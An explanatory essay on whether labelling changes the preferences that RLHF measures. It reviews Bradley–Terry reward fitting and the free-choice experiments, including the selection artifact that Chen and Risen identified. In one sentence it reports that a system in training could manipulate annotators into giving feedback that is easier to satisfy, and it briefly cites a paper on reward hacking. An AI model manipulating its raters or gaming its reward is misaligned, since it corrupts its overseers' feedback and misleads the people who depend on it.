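# Does giving feedback change the human values that preference learning measures?

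## What preference learning assumes about the people who give feedback

Preference learning means training a model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then using its predictions to shape an AI system. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and this label goes into the training data. Developers usually treat labels as measurements of preferences that the annotator already had. But psychologists have long suspected that the act of choosing can change what a person likes. If it does, the labels partly reflect changes in preference caused by the labelling itself.

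Suppose an annotator is comparing two answers to a man who asks whether it would be wrong to move his frail father, who keeps falling but refuses to leave his house, into a care home. Answer A lays out what each of them stands to lose and leaves the decision with the family. Answer B says that a competent adult's refusal settles the matter. The annotator picks A and writes two sentences to explain why. Over the following weeks, she does this several hundred times. Her last label may not come from the same preferences as her first, because picking answers like A and arguing for them may have made her like them more. Or she may only have learned what sort of explanation her reviewers accept.

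The case combines two real kinds of work. In the study behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of prompts whose ideal reply is debatable, and explained their rankings. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, far fewer than several hundred. The repetition comes from paid annotation. As Cox reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user is asking for, rate and critique several ChatGPT replies, then repeat this with the next prompt.

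### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward is easy to write down for a board game but not for a household robot, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives this difficulty as a reason for learning the reward from people instead. Comparisons suit this purpose because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

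The annotator compares two or more answers that the system produced for one prompt, sometimes on a graded scale. For early versions of Claude, the scale had eight points and did not allow ties. Software then reduces the judgement to a label. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs marked only "chosen" and "rejected", so the strength of the judgement is usually lost at this step, and developers seldom make much use of written critiques either.

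Developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. They adjust it until its numbers fit the labels. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards whatever scores well. No annotator needs to see these new answers. Kaufmann and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a limited number of labels can guide training on much more unlabelled behaviour. It also makes each label matter more. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that the system in training treats the reward model's predictions as correct.

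Labels are verdicts and the reward model deals in numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

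Developers fit a reward model by using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from the annotators' choices. As *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) sets out, they adjust the model to maximise the log-likelihood of the labels. To calculate this, they take the probability that the formula gives to the answer the annotator chose in each pair, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. If annotators chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(73/27), very nearly 1. Real training data seldom includes a hundred comparisons of one pair, so developers have to estimate the gaps from many different pairs at once, but they do so in the same way.

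### Where human comparisons still enter training

Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone to train models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer methods alongside RLHF. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers use rubrics, which list explicit criteria for a good answer. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one score.

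Developers still rely on people where no such check exists. Lambert says they use preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models in September 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material the company used after the initial training on text. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), a follow-up article by Cox, cites an internal document on OpenAI projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors. Outsiders can't easily establish how much of these models' final behaviour depends on human comparisons. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the process.

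Annotators can still influence the results when an AI does the judging. For the *Collective alignment* study, OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its systems should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranker's earlier training on data related to human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. People also have to write the rubrics. In OpenAI's CoVal data set, members of the public wrote criteria for each prompt, covering value-sensitive questions. OpenAI notes that people who evaluate answers to such questions weigh caution against helpfulness, or empathy against directness, and rarely just check whether an answer is correct. The care-home question is one such question. If judging changes how people strike that balance, it can affect the rubrics they write as easily as the labels they give.

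### The gap that is supposed to stay put

The formula assumes that r_A − r_B exists before the annotator sees the question and has the same size after she answers it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a broader version of this assumption, that human preferences are "stable, reportable, and aggregable". The narrower question here is whether preferences stay stable while people report them.

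In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF captures genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the method: that each person has a preference about an answer, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. They consider these a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of the criteria, have settled attitudes and work with an interface that does not distort those attitudes, as is plausibly the case for many tasks in which one answer is clearly better. They are more doubtful about value-laden questions, where an annotator may form a preference on the spot. Lambert is more critical, holding that RLHF satisfies essentially none of the axioms behind the use of a single score. Those axioms come from a classical result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which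 applies only to preferences that obey them. One of Lambert's reasons is that preferences "drift during and after labeling".

A moving gap would be easy to miss. Suppose that the annotator would choose answers like A 27% of the time in her first week and, because of the work itself, 73% of the time by her last. Her gap has gone from −1 to +1. With equal numbers of early and late labels pooled, A wins half the comparisons and the fitted gap is zero. The fitted gap is also zero for an annotator who never cared either way. The log-likelihood is a sum, so the order of the labels doesn't affect it, and the standard fit gives the same result for both annotators.

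This is a different problem from carelessness, which gets more attention. Some annotators are careless. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer, and others lost their jobs for letting an AI do the work. But the usual models make some allowance for mistakes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the common treatment of annotators as "noisily rational": a parameter β multiplies the gap between two answers' scores, so choices are random when β is zero and the higher-scoring answer wins more reliably as β grows. Random clicking shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it. If a quarter of the labels are random, a 73% preference for A shows up as 67%, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to about 0.7. (Deliberate sabotage is worse, since enough of it could reverse the order.) The annotator whose gap moves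 from −1 to +1 gives honest, attentive labels throughout, so there are no mistakes for β to account for.

The assumption that people's preferences stay the same while they give feedback has little to do with whether annotators agree. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to respect differences in values, often model people individually. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* adopts low-rank reward modelling, which represents each annotator with a short list of weights estimated from a handful of comparisons. This method handles two people who want different things well, but it still assumes that each person's preferences stay the same during those comparisons. Agreement doesn't guarantee stability either, since a thousand annotators may agree because the same task pushed their preferences in the same direction.

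*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) partly relaxes the assumption. It considers a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer whose early picks are a poor guide to their taste, while a recommendation system tries to infer that taste from the picks. The viewer's behaviour changes over time, but the reward function behind it is fixed, and the viewer does not yet know it. In that case, later labels are better evidence than earlier ones. If labelling changes the taste itself, there is no longer the same reason to prefer later labels, and it may be hard to tell from the labels alone whether a person has discovered their taste or changed it.

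Kaufmann and colleagues mention that a system in training could gain from manipulating people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. But the act of comparing and choosing could change people's values even without manipulation.

### Changed answers, changed preferences and changed values

Suppose the annotator is leaning towards A when a note appears beside the two care-home answers, saying that an AI model recommends B. She marks B. We cannot tell from her label how the note affected her.

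The note may have changed only her answer. A **changed answer** is a different response that disappears when the wording, display or suggestion that caused it is removed. We can test this by showing her the same pair without the note. If she goes back to A, the note changed her label but not her opinion of the two answers.

If she stays with B, the next step is to wait and ask her again. People remember what they said and like to appear consistent, so the same answer five minutes later is weak evidence that her preference has changed. A **changed preference** is a different liking for the same items that persists after the cause is gone, and a month tests persistence better than an afternoon. Even then, the change may be limited to a better opinion of one reply about one man's father.

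A **changed value** is a lasting change that also appears in judgements of new items and in other measures. The last test therefore uses a new item, such as a case in which a family wants to keep a grim diagnosis from a grandmother who has asked to know. This case also involves a person's right to decide about her own life, but the wording is different and there is no note on the screen. An experimenter could also give the annotator a questionnaire about autonomy, or observe how she makes a decision of her own that depends on how much she values it. If her responses there also reflect the thinking behind answer B, the annotation work has changed something she cares about.

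Ghafouri and colleagues use similar observations to judge whether an annotator has a genuine preference at all. They list four signs of one: consistency over time, consistency across equivalent wordings, a fit with related attitudes and success in predicting actual choices. Someone with no settled view may give a different answer next month whether or not the note affected them, and opinions also drift for reasons unrelated to annotation. Each test therefore needs a comparison group of people who judged the same items but never saw the note.

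The evidence that follows has to be judged by whether researchers removed the cause of the change, waited, and then asked about new items. If they never removed the cause, the study can show only that answers changed. If they removed it and waited but asked only about the old items, the study may show a changed preference but not a changed value, however large the effect. The difference also matters to developers, because taking the note off the screen corrects a changed answer but not a changed value, which the annotator carries into her next project and her life outside work.

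The first test is hard to apply when the suspected cause is the choice itself, because an experimenter cannot remove a choice someone has already made the way they can delete a note. They can still run the free-choice experiment, which psychologists have used since the 1950s and in which people rate some items, choose between two of them, and rate the items again.

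## The free-choice experiment and its statistical flaw

Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), reported the original free-choice experiment. The participants were 225 women, mostly second-year students at the University of Minnesota, who believed that they were doing consumer research for several manufacturers. Each of them inspected eight products worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a portable radio and a book of art reproductions, and rated how desirable she found each one on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, she could then choose one of two products to take home. The experimenter said that chance had determined the pair, but he had really picked it from her ratings. One product was always something she had rated fairly highly, at about 5, 6 or 7. The other was either only slightly lower, which made the choice hard, or two to three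 points lower, which made it easier. He packed the chosen product in its box, tied the box with string and put it with her belongings. She then read short reports on four of the products and, with everything out of sight, rated all eight again. (Nobody got to keep anything, and two or three of the women resented it.)

Among women who read reports about other products, the chosen product gained 0.26 points on average after a hard choice and the rejected one lost 0.66, a spread of 0.92. After an easier choice, the spread was 0.62. Among women who read about the good and bad points of the two products they had just chosen between, the spread was 0.79 after a hard choice and only 0.11 after an easier one.

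Brehm was testing his thesis adviser Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do clashes with what they think. Someone who picks the toaster gives up everything good about the radio. She can ease the discomfort by deciding that the toaster is better than she thought and the radio worse, and she has more discomfort to ease if she liked the two almost equally. The theory therefore predicted the spread and predicted that it would be larger after hard choices, but the difference between hard and easy choices was statistically reliable only among the women who had read about their own pair.

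Brehm also accounted for two other explanations. The first is regression to the mean: very high ratings tend to fall when people rate again, and very low ones tend to rise. Brehm estimated this change from products that were not part of any choice and subtracted it to get the figures above. The second is that people may like a thing more simply because they own it. To test this, Brehm gave 30 of the women a product as a gift, without a choice, and their corrected ratings of it did not change.

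Over the next fifty years psychologists repeated the experiment many times and kept finding spread. Taken at face value, the results suggest that annotators' preferences would change most when they like two answers almost equally.

### What a choice gives away

Of the 195 women who had a choice, 48 took the product they had rated lower, and Brehm left them out of the analysis. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that leaving such people out can make a difference appear where none exists, and that the usual way of calculating spread can do the same even if nobody is left out. Their argument starts from the premise that a choice is evidence of what someone already liked.

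Suppose that 100 annotators rate the two care-home answers and each gives both answers the same score. Ratings are imprecise, so an annotator can give equal scores and still prefer one answer. Suppose that half of them actually prefer A by one point, the other half prefer B by one point, and none of them changes her mind. Each then picks one answer, and 75 of the 100 pick the one they actually prefer, which is close to the 73% that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a gap of 1. They then rate both answers again, and on average the new ratings match the true gap.

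For the 75 who picked the answer they really like better, the chosen answer comes out one point ahead. For the other 25 it comes out one point behind. The average lead of the chosen answer is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5

The first ratings were tied, so the whole half point counts as spread, even though nobody's liking for either answer has changed. More generally, if the true gap is g and people pick the answer they like better with probability q, the expected spread is g(2q − 1). This is zero when people choose at random and g when they always choose the answer they like better.

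The half point comes from the sorting. If we ignored the choices and averaged the change in A's lead over B, the annotators who prefer A and those who prefer B would cancel out, and the result would be zero. Once we relabel the answers "chosen" and "rejected", most of the true gaps favor the chosen answer. This spread is a **selection artifact**. It appears even though no preference changed, because the experimenter sorts the items by a choice that carries information about existing preferences. A developer who had annotators score some answers, compare them and score them again would find it too, and could easily mistake it for evidence that the comparisons were changing the annotators' preferences.

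### The theorem and its proof

Chen and Risen set out to prove that this happens in general. They make three assumptions:

- Ratings track preferences, so that on average people's ratings match how much they like things.
- Ratings are noisy. Someone who rates the toaster above the radio probably likes it more, but we can't be certain.
- Choices partly follow preferences, in the sense that people pick the item they like better more than half the time.

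Few psychologists would dispute any of these assumptions. The theorem states that if they hold, a free-choice experiment will on average find positive spread even if no one's preferences change.

The proof starts with a group of people who all rated the toaster one point above the radio. The gap is the toaster's rating minus the radio's.

1. For a person who goes on to choose the toaster, spread is the second gap minus one. For a person who chooses the radio, it is one minus the second gap.
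2. Preferences are stable, so Chen and Risen take the average second gap across the whole group to be one point, as before.
3. Choices partly follow preferences, so on average the people who choose the toaster like it more, relative to the radio, than the people who choose the radio do. Their second ratings will reflect this.
4. The two sets of people differ, but together they average one point. The second gap must therefore be more than one point among those who choose the toaster and less than one point among those who choose the radio. By the definitions in step 1, spread is positive for both.

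Suppose that 75 of 100 people choose the toaster and that their second gap averages 1.5 points. The other 25 must then average −0.5 for the whole group to average 1. The spread is 0.5 for the people who chose the toaster and 1.5 for the people who chose the radio, so it averages 0.75 across all 100.

Brehm's precautions don't remove this flaw. He estimated regression to the mean from products that nobody had chosen between, so his correction can't account for what a choice reveals about preferences. The women who received gifts never showed which of two products they would have picked. Leaving out the 48 women who chose against their ratings has a similar effect to the sorting, because it keeps only those whose choice confirmed their first opinion. Any comparison group of people who never chose still contains the quarter or so who would have chosen against their ratings. Brehm did check the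 48 and found that their ratings had also moved, if anything, in favour of what they chose, so he concluded that leaving them out could not explain his results. But stable preferences would produce the same movement, since these women correspond to the people in the example who chose the radio and showed the larger spread.

Chen and Risen's criticism applies only to experiments in which people make different choices. In another classic kind of dissonance experiment, people agree to write an essay against their own opinion and afterwards agree more with the essay's position. Chen and Risen point out that nearly everyone asked agrees to write the essay, so the experimenter can't tell from the decision who was sympathetic to begin with.

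### Stickers and chocolates

A simpler version of the same mistake affects a well-known study of children and monkeys. In *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) wanted to know whether the urge to justify a choice appears early in life and in other species. They asked 30 four-year-olds to rate stickers by matching them to faces ranging from a straight mouth to a big smile, and looked for sets of three that a child liked equally. Half the children chose between two of the three stickers, and then between the one they had rejected and the third. For the other half, the experimenter gave each child one of the first two stickers at random, so these children had rejected nothing.

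Egan and colleagues reasoned that if choosing had no effect on liking, the children should pick the rejected sticker half the time. They picked it 37% of the time, while children who had not made a first choice picked the equivalent sticker 53% of the time. Rejecting a sticker seemed to have made it less attractive.

Chen and Risen illustrate the problem with an apple, a banana and a cherry. A person seldom likes three fruits exactly equally, even if they get the same rating, and there are six possible orders of preference. If someone picks the apple over the banana, we can probably rule out the three orders in which the banana beats the apple. This leaves apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana, and the cherry beats the banana in two of these three. So we should expect people with unchanging tastes to pick the rejected banana about one time in three, which is close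 to the observed 37%. For the children who never made a first choice, all six orders remain possible, so we should expect a rate of one half.

One third is a lower limit because it assumes that people always pick what they like better. Sagarin and Skowronski (2009) objected to this assumption in *In pursuit of the proper null*, and added that people's preferences don't always form a consistent ranking. Both points raise the expected figure back towards one half. If a child picks the better-liked sticker 90% of the time in both choices, the expected figure becomes 39%. At 75% it becomes 46%. With only 15 children in the group that made a first choice, the standard error on the 37% is nearly six points, too large to distinguish these baselines. The result is therefore compatible with both stable tastes and a modest effect of choosing.

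The results from six capuchin monkeys have the same problem and another of their own. The monkeys chose between M&M's of colours that they had fetched about equally fast in earlier trials. They later took the rejected colour 40% of the time. When the experimenter had instead given them one colour and withheld another, they later took the withheld colour 62% of the time, though a neutral comparison should give 50%. Egan and colleagues suspect that the monkeys thought the experimenter was keeping the better sweet for herself. If so, that suspicion explains part of the difference between 40% and 62%, and the difference doesn't measure the effect of choosing alone.

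### Asking for the choice afterwards

To test whether an artifact actually explains the spread, Chen and Risen asked some people to choose only after the second ranking. Any spread between these people's two rankings can't be a reaction to their choice, because they hadn't made it yet.

In their first study, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen art prints by how much they would like to own them. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half did the second ranking first, without knowing that they would later have to choose. The average spread was 2.20 ranks for people who chose before re-ranking and 1.75 for people who chose after, so about four fifths of the apparent effect of choosing was present in people who had not yet chosen. Both figures were clearly different from zero, and the difference between them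 was not statistically significant.

The second study made the choice matter more. In the first, participants made twelve choices but expected to receive only one of the posters they picked. Each choice had about an 8% chance of deciding which poster they got, so they may have felt little need to justify it. In the second, the experimenter promised 100 students whichever print they chose from the two they had ranked 7th and 9th. The spread was now 1.94 for those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after (p = .06).

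| Average spread, in ranks | Study 1, chose before re-ranking | Study 1, chose after | Study 2, chose before re-ranking | Study 2, chose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.20 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 0.94 |
| People who chose the print ranked 7th | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| People who chose the print ranked 9th | 4.17 | 3.36 | 4.18 | 2.00 |

More than a quarter of the people in the first study, and just under a quarter in the second, chose the print they had ranked 9th. They contribute the most spread per person, since someone who ranks two prints 7th and 9th and later swaps them adds four ranks. If we don't sort people by their choices, the distance between the prints first ranked 7th and 9th barely changed, moving by 0.3 of a rank or less in all four groups.

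The results from people who chose last also rule out a subtler version of the dissonance account, in which people justify their first ranking as if it were a choice. In that case, they should all have moved the 7th print up and the 9th down, but those who later chose the 9th print did the opposite.

Something besides noise may have affected the results of the first study. Nine of the people who chose last had ranked the two prints in opposite orders the two times. Eight of these nine then chose the print they had ranked higher the second time. If both rankings were equally noisy readings of a fixed taste, the first ranking should have matched the choice a little more often than one time in nine. Nine people provide only weak evidence, but tastes may have drifted slightly during the session for reasons unrelated to any choice between those two prints. Such drift would also produce spread once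 the items were sorted by choice, and an experimenter running a conventional free-choice study would attribute that spread to the act of choosing.

In the second study, the artifact contributed about 0.94 ranks, as estimated from the people who chose last. The people who chose first showed one rank more, which the artifact doesn't explain unless it happened to be larger in their group. This difference just misses conventional significance (p = .06), but that isn't evidence of no effect. Calculated from the means and standard deviations that Chen and Risen report, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about two ranks. The same calculation for the first study gives about −0.9 to 1.8, so that study could easily have missed an effect of one rank. Chen and Risen accept that choosing may change preferences, and say that their model may need an extra term for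 dissonance, for learning from one's own choices or for drift.

Even if that extra rank is real, participants were ranking the same fifteen prints again a few minutes later, so it is at most a change in preference, not in values.

### Why the artifact looks like dissonance

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, showed by simulation that the artifact fits the theory very well. If it had added a constant amount to every result, researchers might have spotted it earlier, because it would not have fit the theory everywhere.

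They created artificial participants with a fixed true preference for each of 80 items. To produce a first rating, their program added random noise to the true preference and rounded the result to a ten-point scale. It then paired items with equal ratings and had the participant choose between them based on true preference plus some further noise. For the second rating, it added fresh noise to the same true preferences. The program ran this experiment 10,000 times with ten participants each. The chosen items were rated higher than the rejected ones in the second rating, even though the program did not let choices affect preferences.

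When participants chose between two attractive items, the spread came mostly from lower ratings of the rejected item, whereas with two unattractive items it came mostly from higher ratings of the chosen one. Easy choices, between items rated more than two points apart, produced no noticeable spread.

A dissonance theorist would predict each of these results, because it is uncomfortable to turn down something attractive or accept something unattractive, while an easy choice leaves little to justify. But the statistical artifact would produce the same pattern. An easy choice reveals almost nothing new, because nearly everyone picks the item that they rated higher. Items that people have rated very highly are, on average, slightly overrated, so both ratings in an attractive pair tend to fall the next time. The chosen item is probably the one that deserved its rating, so the rejected item's rating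 falls more. In an unattractive pair, both ratings tend to rise, and the chosen item's rating rises more. Brehm's results for hard choices, in which the rejected product lost more than the chosen one gained, fit either account.

Izuma and Murayama also varied the noise. The artifact shrinks as people choose against their own taste more often, and it vanishes when they choose at random. In the formula g(2q − 1), q is the probability that a person chooses according to their taste.

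The artifact is largest at some middle level of rating noise and small at both extremes. If ratings were perfect, a person would like two equally rated items equally, and choosing between them would reveal no existing preference. As the first ratings get noisier, items that share a rating differ more in how much the person really likes them, and the artifact grows. Noise in the second ratings makes that difference harder to detect, which shrinks the artifact.

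This makes comparisons between groups hard to interpret. Several studies had found less spread among Japanese than among North American participants, and some psychologists concluded that the two cultures differ in how they experience dissonance. Chen and Risen suggest that the difference could instead come from the artifact. If Japanese participants rate more consistently, or let considerations other than personal taste guide their choices, the artifact will be smaller for them whatever they feel afterwards. A comparison of new and experienced annotators would have the same problem, because practice may well change how consistently people rate and choose.

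The same confusion could affect research on amnesia. In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found that people who could not form new memories still raised their ranking of art prints they had chosen and lowered their ranking of those they had rejected. This seemed to mean that a choice can change a person's preferences even if they don't remember making it. Chen and Risen reply that people in their own studies who chose last also showed spread, though they had no memory of a choice because they had not yet made one.

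### Where the theorem fails

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), the mathematical economists Alós-Ferrer and Shi found a mistake in the second step of the proof, in which the average gap between two items stays the same from the first rating to the second. The gap generally changes because of regression to the mean. An experimenter who looks for items that a person has rated far apart will tend to find items whose ratings err in opposite directions, and those errors are unlikely to repeat.

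Their counterexample is a model in which a rating can miss the true value by one point either way and people occasionally choose the item they like less. In an extreme case, a person's true ratings for two items are 1 and 4, but she records them as 0 and 5. The first gap is 5 points. Her next ratings will average 1 and 4, so the expected second gap is only 3, although her tastes are exactly what they were. Suppose she has a 90% chance of choosing the item she really likes better. If she does, the spread is 3 − 5 = −2, and if she doesn't, it is +2. The expected spread is

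0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6

The model satisfies all three of Chen and Risen's assumptions, and the spread is negative. It is also negative when the first ratings are only two points apart. Alós-Ferrer and Shi then simulated 60,000 experiments, each with 40 participants and 80 options, on a scale from 1 to 19. Spread was positive when the first ratings of the items in a pair were equal or nearly equal, and negative when they differed by two points or more.

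Chen and Risen had already recognized part of this problem. In an appendix, they account for regression to the mean by comparing people who choose with a control group who only rate twice. They claim that the people who choose will still show more spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi give a counterexample to this version of the claim too, but it works only if people choose against their own taste more than a fifth of the time.

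Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that Chen and Risen were right about items with equal first ratings: the expected artifact is always positive, provided that equal ratings don't guarantee equal liking and that errors in ratings and choices are independent. There is no initial gap to shrink, so regression to the mean can't offset the effect of sorting. The example of the 100 annotators is one such case. A small initial gap should make little difference, although whether one or two points counts as small depends on how fine the scale is.

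Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree with Chen and Risen that the classic experiment is flawed and that researchers should stop using it, but they disagree about what to do with the old results. They argue that if the spread in decades of studies came only from the artifact, some of those studies should have found negative spread, and such results are rare. They conclude that choosing probably does change preferences, but that the classic experiments have often overestimated the change.

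This argument is weaker than it looks. Dissonance theorists were interested in hard choices, so most of them used closely matched items, for which the artifact is positive. Journals may also have rejected studies that found no spread or negative spread, as Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge. Brehm's own data also include a negative spread. Among the women who made an easier choice and read about both products, the raw ratings of the chosen and rejected products moved 0.37 points closer together. The spread became positive (+0.11) only after the correction for regression.

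The mistake in the proof also doesn't affect what Chen and Risen measured. Their participants chose between prints two ranks apart, a case in which the general theorem doesn't guarantee a spread, and those who had not yet chosen showed a spread of 1.75 ranks in one study and 0.94 in the other. The presence and size of the artifact depend on the items, the scale and the people, so we can't find out how much choosing changed anyone's preferences by subtracting a standard amount from the spread in a classic free-choice study. Researchers have to measure the artifact in the same experiment, as Chen and Risen did by having some participants choose only after they had finished ranking, or make the choice carry no information about taste.

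## How much choosing changes preferences once the flaw is removed

In one corrected design, used by Chen and Risen, a control group chooses only after both rankings. The comparison is fair only if these late choices reveal as much about taste as early ones do, which Chen and Risen checked in their first study. They found that 30% of early choosers and 28% of late choosers picked the print they had ranked lower, while 13% of early choosers and 10% of late choosers contradicted their second ranking. With 40 people in each group, though, this check would detect only a large difference.

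The design also can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of comparing. People who choose early look closely at two prints before they rank everything again, and doing so may change what they like. This matters more for theories of choice than for annotation, since an annotator can't label two answers without comparing them.

Izuma and Murayama describe a 2010 experiment in which Izuma and colleagues used the same control while scanning participants' brains. Spread was larger when people chose before the second rating than when they chose after it, and activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, followed the same pattern. The difference in spread was significant only on a one-tailed test, which does not test for an effect in the opposite direction.

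### Choices that reveal nothing about taste

Another solution is to have people choose without knowing what they are choosing between. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to imagine spending next year's holiday at each of 80 destinations and to rate how happy they would be there, from 1 to 6. They then told the participants that the study was about subliminal decisions, and that two destination names would flash up for two milliseconds, too briefly to read. They asked the participants to press a button for the one they preferred, but only strings of symbols actually flashed up. After each press, the computer displayed two destinations, usually a pair that the participant had rated equally, and put a star over the one on the side they had picked. The participants then rated all 80 destinations again.

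Ratings of the starred destinations rose (p < .03), while ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further experiments, 39 other people watched the computer pick one destination from each pair and pressed a button to show which it had picked. Their ratings did not change.

Sorting can't explain the rise, because participants couldn't express a preference for Greece over Thailand when neither name was on the screen. But the experiment is small, and when Sharot and colleagues directly compared the changes for chosen and rejected destinations, the difference fell short of conventional significance (p < .1). The cover story may also have contributed to the rise. Someone who believes they responded to a hidden word, and then sees a star over Greece, may take the star as evidence of their own taste. The method also leaves out the reading and weighing that make up most of an annotator's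 work.

Egan and colleagues tried to fix their study of children and monkeys in a similar way, with less success. According to Izuma and Murayama, the children made one blind choice, and the researchers then measured the resulting preference with another blind choice, which can't reflect a preference. The monkeys were given only the illusion of a choice, which removes the artifact. But the researchers then measured each monkey's preference over ten real choices, and if choosing changes preferences, those choices could have changed the preference being measured.

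Alós-Ferrer and other colleagues published a third solution in 2012, in which people never choose between the two items that the researchers want to compare. Participants rated 80 items. The researchers took two items, a and b, that a participant had rated equally, and paired a with an item the participant had rated higher and b with one they had rated lower. Most people would then reject a and choose b. If rejecting an item lowers liking for it and choosing it raises liking, people should then prefer b to a.

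Izuma and Murayama point out that some of the artifact returns because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues dropped every case in which a person did not choose as expected. Someone who unexpectedly picks a probably likes it more than their first rating suggested, so dropping these cases leaves too many a's whose first ratings were too high. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also ran a check in which they kept every case and counted a as rejected and b as chosen, whatever the person had done. This avoids the bias from dropping cases, and they still found a significant change. But the check can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because it counts some chosen items as rejected and some rejected items as chosen.

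### The size of the effect

Psychologists compare results across different scales using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In Chen and Risen's second study, the early choosers' spread was one rank larger than the late choosers', and the standard deviation was about 2.6 ranks, so d is about 0.38. In their first study, the difference was 0.45 ranks and the standard deviation was about 3.0, so d is about 0.15.

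Kenworthy and colleagues pooled free-choice experiments in 2011, before many studies had corrected for the artifact. In 2013, Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected experiments: Chen and Risen's two, the brain-scanning study and the blind-choice study. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies, covering 2,191 people.

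| Pooled estimate | Studies | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenworthy and colleagues, uncorrected | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Izuma and Murayama, corrected | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Enisman and colleagues, corrected | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

If d is 0.40 and spread follows a bell curve, a random person who has made a choice has a 61% chance of showing more spread than a random person from the control group. The chance is 57% if d is 0.26, and 50% if there is no effect. An effect of this size is large enough to matter across thousands of labels but would be hard to notice in any one annotator.

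The two corrected estimates are compatible, since their intervals overlap between 0.32 and 0.42. The larger estimate deserves more weight because it draws on ten times as many studies. Enisman and colleagues also found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over others, but the studies averaged only 51 people each, and statistical tests for publication bias can miss it. Pooling studies also won't remove any of the artifact that a correction leaves in, and the indirect design leaves some in when researchers drop cases.

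### A test with real money

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021, *Does choice change preferences?*) ran a much larger experiment, and the journal reviewed their plan before they collected data. They avoided the artifact by making the first choice so easy that almost everyone would choose the same way.

One lottery in the experiment gave a 40% chance of £4.20 and otherwise paid £1.40. Some participants first chose between this lottery and a plainly worse one, such as the same prizes with only a 35% chance of the larger. Others chose between it and a plainly better one, with a 45% chance. The computer randomly assigned the comparisons, so whether people picked or rejected the lottery did not depend on their taste for risk. Everyone then faced a trade-off between the same lottery and a safer one, which gave a 46% chance of £3.50 and otherwise paid £1.60. Participants went through eight sets of lotteries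 like these, and the computer paid out one of their sixteen choices at random.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic analysed the 586 people who had taken the better lottery every time in the first round. People who had chosen the eight target lotteries picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them and 6.06 for people who had never seen them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated from their regression, runs from about −3 to +4 percentage points, with positive values in the expected direction. In the four sets where people found the trade-off hardest, the estimate was between 2 and 3 points in the expected direction, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

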